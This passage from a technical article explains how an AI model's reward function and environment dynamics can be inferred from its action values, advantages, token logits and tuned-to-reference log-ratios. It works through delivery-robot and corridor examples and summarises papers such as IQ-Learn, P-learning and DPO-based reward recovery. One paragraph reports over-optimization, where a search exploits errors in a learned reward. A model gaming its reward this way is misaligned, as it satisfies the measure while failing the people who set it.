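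A reader with a little background knowledge can sometimes infer the level. If the reader knows that waiting has zero reward, then waiting in the Lab has an advantage of 0.9V − V, or −0.1V, where V is the Lab's state value. The reported advantage is −1, so V is 10. Similarly, waiting in the Dock has a reported advantage of −0.6, so the Dock's value is 6. If the reader also knows that going to the Dock has zero reward, they can work out that the Hall's value is 7 and the corridor penalty is −2. Removing the level from a report therefore gives little protection if the model often has an action with a known reward.

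### What the best actions leave open

Someone who sees only which actions are best learns far less. Skalse and colleagues describe a construction that yields all the reward functions with the same best actions, and no others. The state values can be anything. The rewards are then set so that each best action, counting what follows it, is worth exactly its state's value, and every other action is worth less, by any amount.

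In the robot's case, the Lab delivery could be worth 1,000 instead of 10. The corridor could carry a bonus of any size. A reward of 1 for each recommended move and 0 for everything else would also fit, but it wouldn't explain why the robot makes those moves. If the reader can't rule out ties between actions, even a reward of zero everywhere fits.

Watching the model in more than one setting can recover some of the missing information. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an observer who sets a person a series of tasks, each of which adds a known reward to the person's own hidden one. In every state the person can stay or leave for a reference state worth 0, so staying shows that the hidden and known rewards add up to at least 0. The observer then adjusts the known reward for the next task, halving the range of possible hidden rewards for all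 states at once. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks are enough to find each to within about 0.001.

The delivery robot's owners could apply the same method by retraining it with different bonuses for going to the Dock, and they would find that it switches once the bonus passes 1.6. But a reader of the robot's action values can get that number from a single report, without any retraining.

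Cao and colleagues show that policies from two settings can together determine the reward function up to a constant added to every step, if the policies are random in the way that reveals advantages. The settings must share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors or dynamics. In a task that never ends, adding such a constant changes no decision, so no amount of observed behaviour could reveal the constant.

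Suppose the owners also train a second robot with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.8. Its advantage for waiting in the Lab is −2, compared with −1 for the first robot. If d is the reward for delivering there and w is the reward for waiting, then

w − 0.1d = −1 and w − 0.2d = −2

which gives d = 10 and w = 0. The Dock's rewards come out the same way. In the Hall, though, the two robots show only that going to the Lab pays 2 less than going to the Dock. The reader still can't tell a corridor penalty from a Dock bonus, because the robot leaves the Hall at once and never returns, so adding a constant to both Hall rewards changes nothing it does. Cao and colleagues point out the same problem for any state that a model never revisits. An option to wait in the Hall would solve it here.

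They also warn that the method is sensitive to small errors when the two settings are nearly alike. An error of 0.01 in one of the Lab advantages shifts the estimate of d by 0.1 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

### Where each action leads

Recovering the reward from action values requires the value of the next state, so an observer has to know where each action leads or see it happen. IQ-Learn uses observed transitions. It subtracts the discounted value of each observed next state from the action value, and the average of these differences over many transitions is the reward.

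Suppose "to Lab" takes the robot to the Dock by mistake one time in ten, and the reward is −2 either way. The action's value is then −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) = 6.64. The subtraction gives 6.64 − 9 = −2.36 when the robot reaches the Lab and 6.64 − 5.4 = 1.24 when it ends up in the Dock. Neither result equals the true reward, but their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is −2.

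An ordinary user of an advisory system gets such observations without trying. A user who knows the discount factor can work out the penalty from a report in the Hall and the next one in the Lab. The user learns much less about moves that nobody makes. If everyone goes to the Lab, no report comes from the Dock, and the 5.4 for "to Dock" could be any combination of a reward for the trip and the value of the Dock itself.

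### Finding the discount factor

A reader who guesses the wrong discount factor will get the wrong rewards. With 0.95 in place of 0.9, the corridor penalty comes out as 7 − 9.5 = −2.5. The error in the reward is the error in the discount factor times the value of the next state. If the next state is worth 100, assuming 0.98 when the true discount factor is 0.99 makes the inferred reward too high by 1.

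As with the policy, a wrong guess of the discount factor never produces a contradiction by itself, but it often produces an odd-looking reward function. With a discount factor of 0.95, the inferred reward is −0.5 for waiting in the Lab and −0.3 for either waiting in the Dock or going there. With 0.9, all three rewards are exactly zero. A reader might reasonably prefer 0.9 because it gives a simpler reward function, although this relies on a guess about how designers write rewards.

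A reader who knows one reward can calculate the discount factor instead of guessing it. If waiting has zero reward, its value in the Lab is the discount factor times the value of being there, so the discount factor is 9/10, which matches the Dock's 5.4/6. The same calculation works for any action whose reward and next state the reader knows, provided that the next state's value isn't zero. A designer who keeps the discount factor secret to protect the reward function is therefore relying on readers not knowing any of the rewards.

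All of this assumes the model discounts by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies other discounting rules, mainly because human choices seem to fit one in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt).

In their example, with k equal to 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and a reward of 30 arrives one step after the exercise. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home for 0 instead. Recovering the membership's reward of −1 from its value of 1 would require the discounted value of being at the gym to be 2. But being at the gym is worth 0 or −1, depending on what the person does there, and no discount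 factor can turn either into 2. Skalse and Abate show that such a person's behaviour doesn't generally reveal enough to work out even that person's best policy. Most trained models use a constant discount factor, so this is mainly a problem for values that describe people.

### Errors in a trained model's values

If every reported value is within e of the true one, each recovered reward is within

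(1 + γ) × e

of the truth. The action's own value contributes at most e, and the value of the next state contributes at most e times the discount factor. The multiplier is always below 2, which looks mild next to the 200 in Singh and Yee's bound for a discount factor of 0.99.

Small errors in the values can cause large errors in the recovered reward, because values can be much larger than the rewards they contain. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 100. A 1% error in the values is then 1, and the recovered reward could be anywhere from −0.99 to 2.99. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same steady reward has a value of 10, and a 1% error changes the recovered reward by at most 0.19. Rewards are therefore harder to recover from models that plan far ahead, unless their values are extremely accurate.

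That is the worst case, in which the two errors point in opposite directions. Errors that the values share mostly cancel. If every value is 1 too high at a discount factor of 0.99, a recovered reward is off by only 0.01, except at the last step of a task, where there is no later value to subtract. The error in an action's recovered reward depends on how far the reported values miss the Bellman equation for that action, and Q-learning is designed to reduce that gap. Suppose noise has pushed the best value in the Lab up to 13, and training has passed the discounted error back to the Hall, so "to Lab" is 9.7. Both values are wrong, but 9.7 − 0.9 × 13 still gives the correct reward of −2.

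Action values don't reliably reveal rewards when a model hasn't finished training. After two trips to the Lab, the robot from the earlier example had values of 0.75 for "to Lab" and 7.5 for "Deliver". The inversion gives 0.75 − 6.75 = −6, three times the real penalty. The robot had never delivered to the Dock, so its value for doing so was still zero, and a reader would conclude that Dock deliveries are worthless. States that a model rarely visits in training have this problem even when the rest of its values are good. Repeating the query doesn't help, because a fixed network returns the same error every time.

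Designers also often change the rewards before training, and the inversion can recover only the changed version. Suppose they clip every reward to between −1 and 1. The corridor penalty becomes −1 and both deliveries become 1, so "to Lab" has a value of −0.1 and "to Dock" 0.9, and the robot now prefers the Dock. A reader would correctly recover −1, 1 and 1, the rewards the robot was trained on, but these no longer show that its owners valued a Lab delivery more than a Dock delivery.

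Rescaling all rewards by the same factor does less to hide them. If the designers divide all rewards by 10, the reader recovers a penalty of 0.2 and a Lab delivery worth 1, and can still see that the penalty is a fifth of the delivery. The inversion fails if the system instead rescales each state's values separately to run from 0 to 1, because with two actions per state, every report would contain only a 1 and a 0.

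### Experiments with learned values

Garg and colleagues tested the inversion on action values learned from demonstrations. Their method, IQ-Learn, fits soft action values to an expert's behaviour without access to the reward, then recovers the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they don't transfer easily to a new environment.

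*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a block-pushing task and a robot hand that handles a pen. IQ-Learn was much less accurate on these tasks than in the earlier experiment. Its correlation with the true reward averaged 0.53, with a low of 0.34 in the kitchen. The paper's own method averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.67 to 0.84. It ranked rewards somewhat better than it matched their sizes, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

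Chen and colleagues' method has three stages. The first trains a program to imitate the expert and measures how the probability of an action changes as the action changes slightly. If the expert's choices follow soft action values, this gives the slope of the values within each state. As the theory above explains, the slope does not determine their level, so the second stage estimates a separate offset for each state. The third subtracts the discounted value of the next state. When Chen and colleagues left out the offset, results got worse on every task they tested.

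The demonstrations alone can't determine the offset, so the second stage needs another source for it. One source is the end of the task, where the value must be zero. *LS-IQ* (2023), a follow-up to IQ-Learn, also uses known values for transitions into final states. The other source is a preference for small rewards, but this assumption can be wrong. In the parcel example, this preference would favour the version with the less valuable Lab over the true reward, because 7.78 is smaller than 10 and the corridor penalty vanishes.

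Chen and colleagues also clip extreme recovered rewards and standardize the rest, which keeps their reward model's training stable. Clipping could remove a rare, large penalty that someone is looking for. Their accuracy measures might not reveal the loss of scale, since a correlation stays the same if every reward shrinks to a tenth of its size.

The hard part for both methods was estimating the action values from behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that their results got worse when they cut the number of demonstrations to a half and then a quarter, because the values became less reliable away from the expert's recorded actions. Someone who receives a model's action values directly doesn't need to estimate them or guess the offsets. The correlations of 0.53 and 0.77 therefore probably understate what that person could recover from a well-trained model, although neither experiment tested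 this.

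## Do a language model's token scores reveal an objective in the same way?

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Like the delivery robot's report, the result is a list of options with a number beside each. Whether the numbers also behave like action values depends on how the model was trained.

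In one respect, it is easier to infer an objective from token scores than from a robot's reported action values. The robot's readers had to work out the dynamics and the discount factor, but when each token counts as an action, the next state is always known and there is usually no discounting.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that logits fit the equations for soft action values exactly. With T as the temperature from the softmax rule, those equations are:

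probability of a in s = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T)

V(s) = T · log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / T)

If the logits replace Q, the first line is the softmax rule. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, reward functions and soft action values match one-to-one in text generation even without discounting. Any language model's logits are therefore the optimal soft action values for some reward function.

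However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose T is 1 and a model answers a question with two tokens. After the prompt, "Yes" has a logit of 2 and "No" has a logit of 1, so V is log(e² + e¹), or 2.31. After "Yes", a full stop has a logit of 1 and an exclamation mark has a logit of 0, so V is 1.31. The text ends after either token. Subtracting the value of the next state from each chosen token's logit, as in the previous section, gives a reward of 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 for "Yes" and 1 for the full stop.

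| Logits | Reward for "Yes" | Reward for the full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 5 added to both logits after "Yes" | −4.31 | 6 | 1.69 |
| 5 added to both logits after the prompt | 5.69 | 1 | 6.69 |

All three models write the same texts with the same probabilities. Their rewards differ only by potential shaping, which advantages cannot determine either. Q-learning sets the level of the robot's action values by fitting each one to a reward and the value of what follows. Training a model to predict the next token adjusts only the differences between logits, so nothing ties their level to a reward. Logits therefore reveal about as much as advantages do, even though they look like full action values.

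### A reward from next-token prediction

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to extract a reward from a language model without further training. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning and treats the training text as expert behaviour. The method behind IQ-Learn looks for the soft action values that make the expert's choices most probable. Next-token prediction solves the same problem, because it makes the training text as probable as possible using a softmax over logits. The logits are therefore already soft action values that solve it, and subtracting the soft value of the next state from each token's logit gives the reward.

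When Li and colleagues add up these rewards over a whole response, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

total reward = T · log(probability of the response) + V(prompt)

In the example, "Yes" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.53. Its log is −0.63, and adding 2.31 gives 1.69, as in the table. V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so this reward ranks those responses only by the probability the model assigns them.

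To connect this reward to human preferences, Li and colleagues assume that the expert's choices are optimal for one unknown reward function, with a bonus for randomness. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's probabilities would not reveal the true reward. Instead, they bound the error in the predicted preference between two responses. The predicted probability that one is better is off by at most

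T × H × e / 2

where H is the length of the response in tokens and e is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. With T equal to 1 and e equal to 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens and then rules out nothing. An error of 0.01 is also optimistic, since e covers every token in every context, including very rare ones.

The benchmark results are better than this bound would suggest. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Li and colleagues extracted their reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, and compared it with trained reward models and with other methods that need no training. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

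| Reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking the same Qwen model for a verdict | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The high average comes mostly from chat and safety. The recovered reward does little or no better than guessing on code and on the hard pairs.

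The score in these tests also differs from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, multiplying the weight by 0.93 with each token until it reached a floor of 3% at the 50th. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel. If the second token in the earlier example has a weight of 0.93, the original logits give a total of 1.62, but adding 5 to both logits after "Yes" changes it to 1.27. The benchmark score therefore depends partly on the level of the logits, which the theory leaves arbitrary. The levels in a trained network may carry useful information, but the proof gives no reason to expect this. Li and colleagues used different weights for other benchmarks, and a lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model is small enough that the choice of weights could matter.

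### Is it an objective or a habit?

Rafailov and colleagues' result applies to any language model, including one with random weights that writes gibberish. That model is optimal for a reward function that favours its particular gibberish. The existence of a matching reward function is therefore not evidence that a model has an objective.

A recovered reward would be more informative if it predicted something that the model's probabilities do not. Li and colleagues' total reward can't do this, because it is the log-probability plus a constant for each prompt. They similarly conclude that once a model has trained on its own recovered reward, repeating the method adds nothing, because the model is already optimal for the newly extracted reward.

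One round of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score across five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into Python code and fails to solve the problem, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. A model that maximizes its own log-probability gives its most likely answers more often, which would raise its scores if those answers tend to be correct. The scores could therefore have risen even if the original model had no hidden objective.

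The recovered reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for one of four fields and tested which responses it preferred. It picked the response preferred in academic work 77% of the time when given instructions for that field, but 30% of the time when given instructions for entertainment. This is useful for anyone who wants an adjustable judge, but a fixed objective shouldn't reverse when someone edits the prompt. The chat results probably reveal something about the people who wrote and selected the training text, because their preferences affect which responses are probable.

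Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on this reward in *LC-ERD* but criticize it for measuring how likely a line of reasoning is rather than whether it is sound. Their method samples several solutions to a problem, keeps those that pass a check at the end, and combines the model's scores along them into a consensus. A shaping term then penalizes the model for drifting from the consensus. The state values cancel in the combined reward, which removes the arbitrary level of the logits. The paper reports gains in reasoning accuracy of 8.5% to 14.2% over standard rewards of this kind. However, the check adds information about correctness that the logits alone do not contain, so these gains don't show that the logits already contained a sound objective.

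### What a reference model adds

The argument is stronger for a model that developers have tuned with a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy from before this stage. T sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best policy, then

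reward = T · log(tuned probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Direct preference optimization uses this equation to skip the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the human comparisons so that the scaled log-ratio predicts which answer people prefer.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. Answer A explains a specific interaction between them, and answer B is a stock reassurance. With T equal to 0.1, the numbers might be:

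| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −30 |
| Log-probability under the tuned model | −36 | −32 |
| Log-ratio | 4 | −2 |
| Log-ratio times T | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The tuned model is still about 55 times as likely to write B, because B is a common phrase. Li and colleagues' method, applied to the tuned model alone, would therefore rank B higher. The log-ratio ranks A higher because tuning made A more probable and B less probable. Under the usual model of such comparisons, the reward gap of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance that a person prefers A. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the tendencies the model had before tuning and leaves the effect of the reward.

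Because the prompt term is unknown, the rewards could be 0.4 and −0.2 or 10.4 and 9.8. A reader therefore can't tell whether an answer to this question received a higher reward than an answer to a different one. A reader who doesn't know T also can't recover the scale of the rewards, but can still compare the sizes of the gaps between them.

The sign of a log-ratio can also be misleading. Rafailov and colleagues show that when the reference model writes the answers, the average log-ratio is zero if the two models are identical and negative otherwise. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers, so the log-ratios of even those answers should fall on average during tuning. A log-ratio is informative only when compared with that of another answer to the same prompt, and a negative value doesn't mean that people disliked the answer.

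For single tokens, the log-ratio gives the reward up to potential shaping. Rafailov and colleagues examined these token rewards in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had tuned to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, they altered a summary of a job offer by raising the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and changing the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards changed mainly at these two errors. This is promising because the model was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, but it rests on a few examples rather than a measured accuracy.

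A recovered reward also includes errors from training. Rafailov and colleagues searched for summaries that the tuned model gave high probability. When the search kept five candidates at a time, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to human-chosen ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often. With more candidates, the summaries became far too long and GPT-4 preferred them less often. They interpreted this as a sign of over-optimization, in which a search exploits errors in a learned reward.

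### Training token scores as values

Developers can also train token scores to be action values. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) did this in *B-Coder* for a model that writes programs. A program received a reward of 1 for passing all its tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. They started with the logits of an existing code model with 770 million parameters. Because logits contain only relative values, they used them for the advantages and trained a separate part of the network to estimate the state values. They then trained the whole action-value function on the test results.

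Subtracting the discounted next value from each action value gave a reward model without separate training. On average, the total recovered reward was highest for correct programs, followed by those that failed tests, those that crashed and those that didn't compile. This matches the order of the true rewards.

Yu and colleagues used the recovered reward to choose among programs without running them. Another model, CodeRL, made 256 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests, and picking the top-ranked program raised the success rate from 1.29% to 2.04%. Choosing among 512 of B-Coder's own attempts at simpler Python problems, which it hadn't trained on, raised the rate from 13.5% to 20.1%. The ranking clearly contained information about correctness, though the contest rates were low because the models were small and the problems hard. Someone who saw only B-Coder's logits would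 miss the state values, which come from a separate output.

In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) put values into the log-ratios instead. They searched through possible solutions to mathematics problems to estimate the value of each reasoning step, then trained the model so that its scaled log-ratio for a step matched the reward plus the change in value. Three rounds raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school problems from 74.6% to 80.6%. If the fit is good, anyone with both models' probabilities can work out how much each step improved the chances of a correct answer.

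### Reconstructing a reward from text alone

Several groups have tried to recover the reward behind a tuned language model from its answers, without using token scores. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the original model's internal features, to score non-toxic text from the tuned models above toxic text from the originals. This reward classified 500 held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

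These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original reward, so they can't be exact copies of it. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the smaller model's reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions that classified about equally well gave quite different scores, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers also knew in advance that toxicity was the target and chose their examples accordingly, which an outsider looking for an unknown objective couldn't do.

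In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. Each batch of paired answers from the tuned and original models narrows the distribution, and the method flags prompts on which the plausible rewards differ. They report that retraining the original model with the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. But their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer and doesn't depend on the prompt. The distribution covers only rewards of that form, so narrowing it doesn't reduce uncertainty about any term the assumption excludes.

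*Learning from Failures* (2025) instead focuses on the pairs that a fitted reward gets wrong or that are difficult for it, because these can reveal distinctions that ordinary fitting misses.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link to the log-ratio. It trains a network to pick out the tuned model's answer from among several baseline answers. The best possible score for this task is the log-ratio between the two models plus a constant for each prompt, which is the same quantity that direct preference optimization uses. The network learns this score from sampled text alone. Its scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or above in every configuration. New models trained on the reconstructed reward won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original tuned models.

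This is good evidence that withholding token scores doesn't keep a reward secret from someone who can sample from both models. A reconstructed reward may still fail on unfamiliar text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a small rewording creates a state that a reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can change sharply when the meaning stays the same.

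### What an interface gives away

Some commercial interfaces return only text, while others can also return log-probabilities for the chosen token and a few of the most likely alternatives. If a model's weights are downloadable, users can read every logit.

Because the level of the logits is arbitrary, an interface that returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would reveal nearly as much about a reward as the logits do. These log-probabilities multiplied by T are the soft advantages. A short list of likely tokens reveals less, because scoring answer A in the medicine example requires the log-probability of each of its tokens, and some may not be on the list.

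Estimating the same number by counting samples would be impractical, because an answer with a log-probability of −36 turns up about once in four quadrillion attempts. Beigi and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its network learns from many different answers and generalizes to new ones.

The reference model may be harder to get than the scores. Developers of downloadable models often publish a pretrained version alongside the tuned one, but reinforcement learning may have started from an unpublished model in between. A reader who uses the pretrained version gets a log-ratio that mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of everything else the developers did after pretraining. If the developers first trained the model on polite example answers, politeness would look like part of the reward even if the reward didn't depend on it.

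## What do action values reveal about the environment?

Action values depend on an environment's dynamics as well as its reward, so someone who sees the values and already knows the reward can try to work out where each action leads. In some environments, the dynamics are worth protecting. A navigation robot's dynamics include the floor plan of a building, and a treatment model's include how patients respond to a drug. A language model's dynamics are already known, because the next state is the current text with the new token added.

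*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) does this for environments where each action has only one possible result. It rearranges the Bellman equation to give the value of the next state:

V(next state) = (Q(s, a) − R(s, a)) / γ

If a reader of the delivery robot's report knows that going to the Dock has zero reward, they can divide the action value of 5.4 by the discount factor of 0.9 to get 6, the value of the next state. Only the Dock has a state value of 6, so the action must lead there. The method works for any known policy, but it fails if two states have the same value.

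### Different buildings with the same values

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five rooms, numbered from left to right. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal room, which ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. A room's arrival value is the reward for entering it plus the discounted value of being there. This value is 1 for the goal room and is multiplied by 0.9 for each extra move needed to reach the goal.

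| Arrival value | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in room 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Goal in room 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With the goal in room 3, a reader who doesn't know how the rooms connect can't tell whether moving right from room 1 leads to room 2 or room 4. The move has a value of 0.9, which is the arrival value of both rooms, so the report would be the same if the move led to room 4. Researchers use the term value equivalence when different dynamics give the same values. With the goal in room 5, the same move has a value of 0.729, which matches room 2 but not room 4, so the reader can rule out room 4.

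### P-learning

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out when the values for several goals leave only one possible set of dynamics. Each goal has its own reward function. They assume that the reader knows all of these reward functions, the policy for each goal and the discount factor, and can look up the action values in any state. The reader can then calculate every arrival value:

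M(s′, g) = R(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g)

where g is the goal and the reward depends only on the goal and the state the model enters. This leaves the dynamics as the only unknown in the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

For any one state and action, each goal gives one linear equation in which the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states.

Letcher and colleagues solve the equations with a method they call P-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the environment until it fits them:

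new P = old P − α · Mᵀ(M · old P − Q)

P lists the next-state probabilities for one state and action, Q lists that action's value for each goal, M is the table of arrival values with one row per goal, and α is the step size. The bracket contains the gaps between the predicted and reported values. Multiplying by Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) turns those gaps into a correction for each probability.

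Suppose a reader of the corridor robot's values knows that moving right from room 1 leads to either room 2 or room 4, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. If the reader has only the values for the goal in room 3, the predicted value is 0.9, which matches the reported value, so the guess never changes. A reader who started from 90% and 10% would also keep that guess. If the reader also has the values for the goal in room 5, the 50% guess leads to a prediction of 0.8145 for that goal, but the reported value is 0.729, and the updates continue until room 2 has a probability of 100%. Letcher and colleagues prove that when several answers fit equally well, P-learning settles on the one closest to the initial guess.

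For large environments, a neural network replaces the list of probabilities. P-learning needs no new experience of the environment because it samples from the guessed dynamics.

### How many goals are enough?

If every action has only one possible result, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. "Almost every" means that drawing each state's reward at random from a continuous range has zero probability of producing a tie. The common choice of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere can be an exception, as the corridor shows. Adding a little random noise to the rewards removes the ties, but the reader then has to know the noisy rewards.

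The values don't have to be exact. If Δ is the smallest difference between two states' arrival values and m is the number of actions, the proof guarantees perfect recovery from one goal when every value is within

Δ / (2(1 + γm))

of the truth. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γm, but its proof divides by it.) With the goal in room 5, Δ is about 0.073 and the robot has two actions, so errors of up to 0.013 do no harm. In a longer corridor, the arrival values of two neighbouring rooms 50 moves from the goal would differ by only 0.0005. The far end of a large building is therefore much harder to recover than the area around the goal.

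Working out how a random environment behaves requires action values for more goals than a deterministic one does. Suppose room 4 also has a lift, whose value is 0.81 when the goal is in room 5. The lift might always go to room 3. Or it might fail to move 47% of the time and otherwise go to room 2, which gives the same average value. Values for the goal in room 3 would distinguish these explanations, since the lift would be worth 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

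In general, Letcher and colleagues require at least as many goals as states. The action values then determine the environment uniquely for almost every set of reward functions. If each state serves as a goal, this also holds for almost every policy and for all but a finite number of discount factors. In one three-state example, recovery fails only when the discount factor is 1/√2 (about 0.707).

Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. With at most N possible next states, N − 1 goals are generally enough for a reader who knows which states they are, and 2N − 1 for one who doesn't. A reader can often work out which states are possible from a building's layout. In the corridor, a reader who knows that a robot can only move to a neighbouring room can rule out room 4 without a second goal.

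### Why other policies and discount factors don't replace goals

An earlier section showed that a second discount factor can help a reader recover rewards from advantages. But Letcher and colleagues prove that, in general, no number of extra discount factors or policies can replace extra goals.

Their counterexample has states that the model can never leave. Suppose a button sends a robot to room A, B or C, where it stays forever and earns 0, 1 or 2 per step, respectively. If each room has a probability of one third, the robot earns an average of 1 per step, so pressing the button has a value of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 at 0.5. Probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% give the same average and therefore the same values. Changing the policy doesn't help distinguish the two cases either, because the robot has no useful choices once it is in a room.

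A second goal, with a reward of 1 per step in room B and 0 elsewhere, would show which set of probabilities is correct. At a discount factor of 0.9, the button's value would be 3.3 with equal probabilities and 6 with the other set.

The counterexample shows that another policy isn't guaranteed to help, but in some environments it does. In the corridor with the goal in room 3, a robot that always moves left reaches the goal from room 4 but not from room 2, so the two rooms no longer have equal values.

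### Experiments with P-learning

Letcher and colleagues tested their theory on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents with a variant of Q-learning, extracted the dynamics, and used them to plan routes for new tasks in which the agent had to reach a target while avoiding certain cells.

| Version | What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Result on new tasks |
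|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It goes the way it chose | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | It goes the way it chose half the time, and otherwise veers left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four special cells send it to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers added noise to the rewards in the deterministic version to prevent ties. In the windy version, they limited the extraction method to five candidates for the agent's next position, its current cell and the four neighbouring cells. The theory calls for four goals in this case. The teleporting result is more surprising because 20 goals were enough, while the general theorem calls for 68. This may be because most cells in that version still behave predictably.

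Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to move its fingertip to any of four positions, far fewer goals than their theory requires for a continuous environment. The learned values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the dynamics extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. This is probably because errors shared by successive values can cancel, as they did in the reward calculation.

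The figure of 0.00012 may also partly reflect the initial guess. The extraction method started close to the assumption that nothing moves, which is nearly right if the arm moves only slightly at each step. Planning is a harder test because a model in which nothing moves cannot be used to guide the arm. Plans made with the extracted dynamics were nearly optimal for a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, for a specified pair of joint angles, and for a specified pair of joint speeds. The training rewards never depended directly on speed.

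In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Dynamics extracted from an agent with four position goals had an error of about 0.007. Dynamics extracted from a second agent, trained on four speed goals, were about 42 times closer to the first agent's extracted dynamics than to the true dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can contain nearly the same model of the world. But the two sets of extracted dynamics shared most of their mistakes, and some of these may come from the extraction method rather than from the agents.

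In Reacher, the environment's dynamics could be extracted more accurately from the action values of better-performing agents. Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its extracted dynamics was −0.98. Network size probably affects both, so this doesn't show that better performance by itself causes the leak. But an owner who improves an agent by enlarging its network would still tend to leak more about the environment.

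In experiments by Letcher and colleagues, extraction always took less than ten seconds, but the environments were all small simulations. Their theory excludes environments that the agent can only partly observe. For continuous environments with random outcomes, it covers only agents that follow the same policy for every goal.

The main obstacle to inferring the environment's dynamics is that an ordinary reader has values for too few goals. Letcher and colleagues could look up values for every goal an agent had trained on, but an advisory model usually has one reward function. In a random environment, the model's values will normally fit many different sets of dynamics, even if the reader knows the reward exactly.

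### Recovering dynamics from choices alone

Someone who can set an agent's goals may not need its action values to learn the environment's dynamics. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers these dynamics from an agent's choices between two bets.

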